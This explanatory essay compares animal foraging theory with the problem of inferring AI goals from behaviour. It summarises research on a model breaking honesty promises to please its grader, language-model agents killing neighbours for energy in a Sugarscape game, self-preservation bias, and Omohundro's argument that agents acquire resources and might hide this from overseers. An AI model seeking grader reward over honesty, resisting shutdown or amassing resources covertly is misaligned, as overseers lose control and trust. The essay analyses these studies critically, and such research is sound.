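Armstrong and Mindermann's result goes further than the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh divided that ambiguity into two parts. One part is harmless because it comes from changes, such as doubling every reward, that leave the agent's preferences the same. An observer can remove the other part by watching the agent in enough different environments, provided that it acts optimally in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann don't assume that the agent acts optimally, and without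 that assumption even unlimited observation may not be enough to remove the ambiguity.

Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour probably won't reveal its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Any pair that fits the behaviour can be used to compute the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. A planner that just follows the policy, combined with a reward of zero everywhere, is hardly more complicated than the policy, so it comes close to this minimum. A realistic account of someone's wants and biases should need a longer program. The perfectly wrong agent is also about as simple as the perfectly rational one, since one can be turned into the other by adding a minus sign to the reward and another to the planner. These claims depend on using a reasonable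 programming language, which nobody has defined precisely, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them semi-formal.

The argument shows that behaviour alone cannot establish a goal, but goals may still be knowable because observers usually have other information or assumptions to use. Armstrong and Mindermann say that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about the planner or the reward, which it cannot infer from the behaviour. People often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so they presumably share some of these assumptions. In the bush example, the observer could learn from moving the bushes only by assuming that each forager did its best given its beliefs, costs and patience.

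### Adding assumptions about the agent

In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) assume that an agent acts almost optimally given its beliefs, but that those beliefs may be wrong. They then search for the combination of beliefs and rewards that makes the observed actions most probable.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated animal that foraged from two boxes. Food appeared and vanished at random in each box, and a coloured light gave an unreliable clue to whether any was there. The animal could travel between the boxes, press a button to open one, or rest. The researchers gave it false beliefs about how quickly food came and went, along with penalties for travelling and for pressing the button. The method recovered these beliefs and penalties fairly well from 5,000 time steps of behaviour.

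The remaining errors resemble the bush example. The method overestimated how plentiful the animal thought the food was, which on its own would have made the animal press the button more often. It also overestimated the cost of pressing, which offset the first error. A second simulated animal with the inferred beliefs and costs behaved much like the original, so the behaviour gave little sign of either error. Wu and colleagues expect more data to reduce such errors. That should work when the simulation matches the method's assumptions, as it did here, but a real animal may not plan the way the method assumes.

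A wrong assumption about an agent can seriously distort the goal inferred from its behaviour. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases, such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism, and tried to infer their rewards. When they treated systematic mistakes as random, as standard methods do, the result could be worse than keeping the initial guess.

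When Chan and colleagues modelled the bias correctly, many of the biased people revealed more about their rewards than perfectly rational people did. In one example, a far-sighted driver changes lane in the same way whether or not they care much about speed, because that is the best plan in either case. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the wrong side if they want speed, and stays put if they don't. However, the bias is useful only to an observer who knows about it, as Chan and colleagues did because they had introduced it themselves.

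Observers of trained AI systems may know more, because people designed the training. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared a language model's responses before and after training on human preferences. They assumed that this training changes a response's probability by an amount that depends on its reward in a known way, so they could infer the reward from the change. In tests where they could compare the reconstructed rewards with the real ones, the correlation was at least 0.89. They aim only to find a reward function that explains the change, which may differ from the one used in training.

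### Changing what a language model believes

Knowing the exact reward used in training is not enough to determine what the trained model pursues. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a language model's work. A model that tries to do what its developers want behaves the same as one that tries to get a high score from the grader, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

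Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated these two goals by changing the model's beliefs. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. If the preferences were stated in the prompt instead, a capable model might recognize the test and do what it thinks the testers want to see.

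They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. One test made the model choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a task. A late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent of the time when they said that it rewarded honesty. The figures for an early version were 40 and 24 percent. The difference between a version's two rates is more informative than either rate alone, because both sets of documents discuss honesty and may have made the model more honest in general.

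Another test makes it less likely that the early version responded less simply because it had absorbed the documents less well. The researchers also instilled beliefs about each party's preferences on harmless points of coding style, such as which of two equivalent ways to write a loop they favoured. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents set users against developers. Training therefore seems to have made the model more responsive to the grader in particular, though the strength of the trend varied from test to test.

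This is good evidence that the model's beliefs about the grader influenced its behaviour, but it doesn't show why the model cared about the grader. A model might value approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding further training that would change that goal. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both.

### Looking inside the model

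Researchers can also try to read an artificial agent's beliefs from its internal activity, which could help to separate a false belief from an unusual goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI language model, to reach a goal square on a grid with walls. The model could see the whole grid. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict what each square contains. The predictions gave them a rough map of what the model appeared to believe.

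On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Many apparent failures may therefore have been sensible actions based on an imprecise picture of the grid. But there are only four possible moves, so some of these matches must be coincidences. Overall, about 87 percent of the model's moves were right on the real grid, compared with 82.5 percent on the decoded map, so the map is an imperfect guide to whatever the model was using.

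Some errors looked more like the pursuit of an unintended goal. In one version of the task, the grid contained a key but no door for it to open. The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of attempts, and three quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. The observations fit that explanation, but they also fit the model mistakenly believing that it needed the key.

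In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure beliefs and preferences separately in the same model. They used probes to estimate its beliefs, and inverse reinforcement learning to infer from its moves how much it valued each state. Their belief-action gap is the expected value the model loses by taking its chosen action instead of the best one according to those estimates. The gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to act immediately to 0.268 when it could reason first. The probes became less accurate at locating the model on the grid after it reasoned, so more accurate beliefs about its position do not seem to explain the improvement.

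The inferred preferences are the weak part of this measurement. They predicted only 29.2 percent of the model's moves on new states before reasoning and 45.2 percent after, while random guessing among four moves would be right about 25 percent of the time. Okcu and colleagues also inferred the preferences separately for the two conditions, so the two gaps may not be on the same scale. A large gap could mean that the model failed to act on its preferences or that the method inferred them incorrectly.

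Editing the model's written reasoning gave clearer results. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched to that choice if it had given its eventual action a probability below 0.7, and still switched 62.5 percent of the time if that probability was 0.95 or more. Targeted changes to the model's internal activity had little effect, even at a point where that activity strongly predicted how firmly the model had decided. Finding information in a model with a probe therefore doesn't show that the model's choice depends on it.

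## Exploration and resource acquisition in AI agents

In the marginal value theorem, a forager already knows the average rate of gain in its habitat and only has to decide when to leave each patch. In an unfamiliar habitat, it must also find out what the patches hold, which takes time it could have spent feeding. This is the explore-exploit trade-off, between using the best known option and trying others to learn about them. An observer who assumes the forager already knows its habitat can misread its goal, because a visit to gather information may look like a preference for poor food.

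### Great tits and bumblebees

The simplest version of the trade-off is the two-armed bandit, in which a player repeatedly chooses between two slot-machine levers that pay out at different, unknown rates. Whether an unfamiliar option is worth trying depends on how many choices remain. Suppose one feeder gives a bird food on 60 percent of visits, while a second feeder's rate could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, all equally likely. With three visits left, the bird should stay with the first feeder, because it can expect 1.80 items there and 1.78 if it starts by testing the second. With four visits left, it should test the second, because it can then expect 2.43 items instead of 2.40. The second feeder's expected rate is only 50 percent, but the bird now has enough visits left to benefit if the actual rate turns out to be high.

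Krebs, Kacelnik and Taylor gave great tits a problem of this kind in 1978. Bean and colleagues (1999) report that the birds first sampled two new patches, then fed almost exclusively from the better one. Kacelnik's doctoral thesis, *Studies of foraging behaviour and time budgeting in great tits* (1979), covers experiments in which food came after an unpredictable number of responses. Kacelnik calculated the best balance between exploring and exploiting over a limited period, and the birds came close to it.

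Bumblebees were less decisive. In *Bees in two-armed bandit situations*, Keasar, Rashkovich and colleagues (2002) let each of 72 bees make 300 visits to a set of ten blue and ten yellow artificial flowers. A full flower held 1 microlitre of sugar solution. After a bee emptied a flower, a computer either refilled it at once or left it empty, and the probability of a refill depended on the flower's colour. The researchers used seven pairs of probabilities, and each bee experienced one pair.

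When one colour always refilled and the other never did, the bees visited the rewarding colour almost exclusively. When both colours refilled some of the time but at different rates, the bees gradually came to prefer the better one but kept visiting the other. They specialized more when the better colour refilled three or four times as often as the other than when it refilled twice as often. This agrees with a model in which sampling is more useful when the options are harder to tell apart.

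Keasar and colleagues reproduced the main trends with the learning rule that Montague's model bee used, but with a learning rate of 0.02 instead of 0.9, so their simulated bees drew on dozens of past visits, not just the last one. When the two colours had refilling probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the simulated bees made 82 percent of their visits to the better colour. That earns 0.69 rewards per visit, compared with 0.8 for a bee that visits only the better colour.

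Keasar and colleagues suggest that the real bees' habit of varying their choices helps them in the field, where the quality of flowers changes and a bee that ignores every other species has to fly further. The experiment cannot separate these two benefits, because neither was present in it. An observer who assumed that the bees knew the refilling rates might conclude instead that they liked variety.

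### What depletion teaches a forager

A forager can also learn from the patch it is using up. *Resource depletion accelerates rate learning but not composition learning in patch foraging* (Kilpatrick and El Hady, 2026) models a patch in which each find makes the next one slower to come. After two finds, the rate of finds drops by 40 percent in a patch that began with 5 items, but by only 4 percent in one that began with 50. The spacing of the finds therefore reveals how rich the patch was. In rich habitats, the modelled forager learned the initial rate up to three times as fast as it would have if patches never ran down, but this advantage disappeared in poor habitats.

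Depletion does not help the forager learn what fraction of patches are rich, because each patch is only one example however long the forager stays. If 40 percent of patches are rich and the forager can always tell whether a patch is rich, its estimate after 40 patches is typically off by about 8 percentage points. Halving that error takes another 120 patches.

A forager that seeks information may stay in a patch longer or leave sooner than one that seeks food, depending on what it doesn't know. To learn how much a patch holds, it should stay until the patch is nearly empty. It should leave rich patches early if it is trying to learn how common they are, so that it can sample more patches.

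In one set of simulations, a food-seeking forager typically stayed in a patch for 3.5 units of time when travel was short and 8.2 when it was long, while an information-seeking forager stayed for about 31 in both cases. Curiosity could therefore also explain overstaying. But animals usually stay longer when travel takes longer, so they are probably not seeking information of this kind alone.

### When a language model should stop thinking

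Language models face a similar stopping decision. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each further token (a word or part of a word) uses computing time but may not improve the answer. In *Re-FORC*, Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that predicts how likely a model is to answer correctly after a given number of further tokens. They then assigned a penalty to each token and used a Gittins index to decide whether the model should continue.

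The Gittins index of an option is the guaranteed reward that would be exactly as good as pursuing that option. As *Modeling Human Decision-making in Generalized Gaussian Multi-armed Bandits* (2013) recounts, Gittins developed it for bandit problems with no fixed end. For a language model, let a correct answer be worth 1, let $c$ be the price per token, and let $p$ be the chance that $n$ more tokens produce a correct answer. The index $g$ is the value at which the expected improvement just pays for the tokens:

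$$p(1-g) = cn, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g = 1 - \frac{cn}{p}$$

The model should continue if $g$ is higher than the expected reward of its best answer so far. Suppose generating 1,000 more tokens carries a total penalty of 0.1 and gives a 50 percent chance of a correct answer. Then $g$ is 0.8, so the model should continue unless its current answer is at least 80 percent likely to be right. If the chance is only 20 percent, $g$ falls to 0.5. Re-FORC makes this comparison for many values of $n$ and uses the most favourable one.

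On four sets of mathematics problems, the method reduced the computation used by a small model, Qwen3 4B, by 26 percent compared with fixed token limits, without reducing its accuracy. The predictor was sometimes overconfident, which made the model continue for too long. An observer could easily mistake this overstaying, caused by a false belief, for a preference for long reasoning.

Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, directly trained a model to decide when to stop gathering information. They simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient and looked for a single answer that raised the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 50 percentage points. They then made a second version of the conversation, replacing that exchange with a less useful one. The model learned to stop after the first version, continue after the second, and explain each decision.

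Before training, the model rarely stopped asking questions, however much information it had. Ordinary training on unpaired examples mostly taught it to stop as conversations grew longer, like a bird that spends a fixed time in every patch. Training on paired examples taught it to stop when it had the information it needed. It then diagnosed more cases correctly than a rule that fixed the number of questions at the model's average.

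The benefit of the written reasons is less clear. In a test on 102 conversations, the original model made the right decision 57 percent of the time. Training on the pairs alone raised this to 85 percent, but training on the pairs with reasons raised it to only 66 percent. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model trained without reasons had overfitted to conversations like those in its training data.

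The comparison with patch leaving is limited because a bird leaves one bush for another, while a model that stops reasoning about a single question may have nothing else to do. Re-FORC therefore relies on a user to set the minimum expected gain per token that justifies more reasoning. If a model instead had a long queue of questions and a fixed supply of tokens, the right minimum would be the average number of correct answers it could get per token, as in the marginal value theorem.

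The returns also differ, because a bird gains energy from each berry it eats, while a model's partial reasoning is worth nothing until it leads to a better answer, and extra information can even mislead the model. Returns also don't always diminish, since the next question a model asks a patient may be the decisive one. A model that stopped as soon as progress slowed could stop just before reaching a much better answer, which is why Re-FORC looks many tokens ahead.

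Research agents, which search for material and write reports, do have other places to look. The agent in *Not Worth Another Token* (2026) used 375,400 tokens and 57 minutes per report when it kept everything it found. The paper proposes scoring each search and each retrieved item by how much it adds to what the agent already has, and dropping those below a threshold. This resembles the prey model more than patch leaving, because the agent is deciding which items to take.

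### Why most goals make resources useful

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to acquire resources. He assumed an agent that chooses the actions it expects to serve its goal best. All action and computation require space, time, matter and energy, and having more of these helps an agent achieve almost any goal more fully or reliably. Such an agent therefore has a reason to acquire resources even if nobody gave it that aim, and will do so unless it has a stronger reason not to. A chess program, for example, could play better with more computers. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the parallel argument about survival, that an agent must keep operating to achieve any goal.

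These premises support the claim that resources are useful, but they don't determine how much an agent will collect. The marginal value theorem doesn't determine this either, because a pure rate maximizer that leaves one patch keeps collecting at the next. In other foraging models, risk, satiation, and the time and energy spent foraging limit the total collected.

The downsides of acquiring resources should restrain an artificial agent too, provided that they count against its goal. Suppose its chance of success with $x$ units of resources is $1 - e^{-x/10}$, and acquiring each unit sets it back by the equivalent of 1 percentage point of success. It should stop at 23 units, because the next one would add less than 1 point. If each unit sets it back by only a tenth as much, it should stop at 46. If acquiring resources has no downside, it should never stop, although its chance of success can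 never exceed 100 percent. An agent with an open-ended goal, such as producing as much of something as possible, might not stop even when there are downsides. Harm to others restrains the agent only if its goal includes their welfare or if they can penalize it.

Animals also need time for activities other than feeding. Kacelnik found that great tits were readier to sing and to confront intruders when feeding became less profitable. Kacelnik, Houston and Krebs (1981) studied the conflict between feeding and watching for rivals in *Optimal foraging and territorial defence in the Great Tit (Parus major)*. An AI agent that can run several copies of itself might gather resources and watch for rivals at the same time, though the copies would still compete for computing power.

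Foraging theory's account of risk may apply only partly to AI agents. Predators can kill a foraging bird, but an agent with backups loses less when one copy is destroyed. The risk that people will detect it and shut it down could deter it from taking resources, or only from taking them openly. Danger can also encourage collecting resources, because reserves protect against future shortages.

Of the limits on animal foraging, satiation is the least likely to apply to AI agents. An animal can eat and store only so much, whereas an AI agent could keep money or computing power indefinitely. Its designers could give it a goal that a fixed amount of resources would satisfy. But if the agent is never completely certain that it has succeeded, it may still seek more resources to check, unless checking uses more resources than the extra certainty is worth.

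### Language models in a world of scarce energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language models in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for resources on a grid. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, while each food source supplied 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could also reproduce, share energy, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt included these rules but gave the agents no goal.

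In the harshest test, two agents began next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 percent of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50 percent, and the other five models never attacked. After the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game," GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's remained at 50 percent.

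Masumori and Ikegami do not report the number of trials, but it was probably six for each model and prompt. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the averages and standard deviations for sharing also fit six trials. GPT-4o therefore seems to have attacked in five of six trials under the first prompt and one of six under the second. If the prompt had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 8 percent of the time. Attack rates of zero are weak evidence too, since a model that attacks a third of the time has a 9 percent chance of never attacking in six trials.

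Masumori and Ikegami take GPT-4o's response to the extra sentence as a sign that its earlier attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. Role-play explains the change at least as well. Energy was equally scarce under both prompts, but the extra sentence probably changed how the model interpreted the scene. Even the original prompt's rules about energy, death and killing, and its request for the agent's "thoughts and feelings", suggest a story about survival. Milder words for killing made little difference in preliminary tests, but those versions still offered attack as a way to get energy.

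In another test, the researchers instructed agents to collect treasure within 20 steps. GPT-4o always complied when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when the path crossed poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time in both conditions. The prompt warned that an agent stepping on poison would "die soon", so an agent that cared only about the treasure might also have hesitated, because it could die before reaching it. The test cannot distinguish this instrumental reason for survival, which Omohundro described, from a drive to survive for its own sake.

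Once they had plenty of energy, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled near the food, as a well-fed animal might, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring even though moving used more energy than staying still.

Newer models have since replaced all eight, and the closest later studies do not repeat the two-agent test. *You Only Align Once* (2026) uses language models in Sugarscape but studies trade and cooperation. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents stopped operating when they ran out of tokens, and when they competed, they sometimes gave one another self-serving recommendations.

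*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compares language models with agents that follow fixed rules in a similar resource game. The rule-based agents could match the models' overall attack rates, so a high attack rate can occur without a survival drive. They could not reproduce how the models' behaviour changed with the prompt, a change that role-play would explain.

Other researchers have looked for a survival motive more directly. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) reports that strengthening or weakening a pattern of internal activity associated with self-preservation changed how models misbehaved under threat. That suggests the misbehaviour has an identifiable internal cause, but this cause could be a character the model is playing.

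*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* asks a model to choose between an existing AI system and its replacement, first in the role of one and then in the role of the other. If the model favours whichever system it is playing, even though the performance figures are the same, its role has influenced its choice. However, it might be arguing for that system only because it thinks the role requires it.

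Even a genuine survival drive would not confirm Omohundro's claim about resources. *Human Values Matter* (2026) distinguishes taking what an agent needs to survive from accumulating a surplus, for example by attacking others when it is already secure. GPT-4o's attacks were for survival, because both agents were about to starve. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) examined two studies of self-preservation and found that they supported it only weakly, and that role-play was still a possible explanation. Both studies exposed models to an immediate threat, and neither tested whether the models would gather resources in advance.
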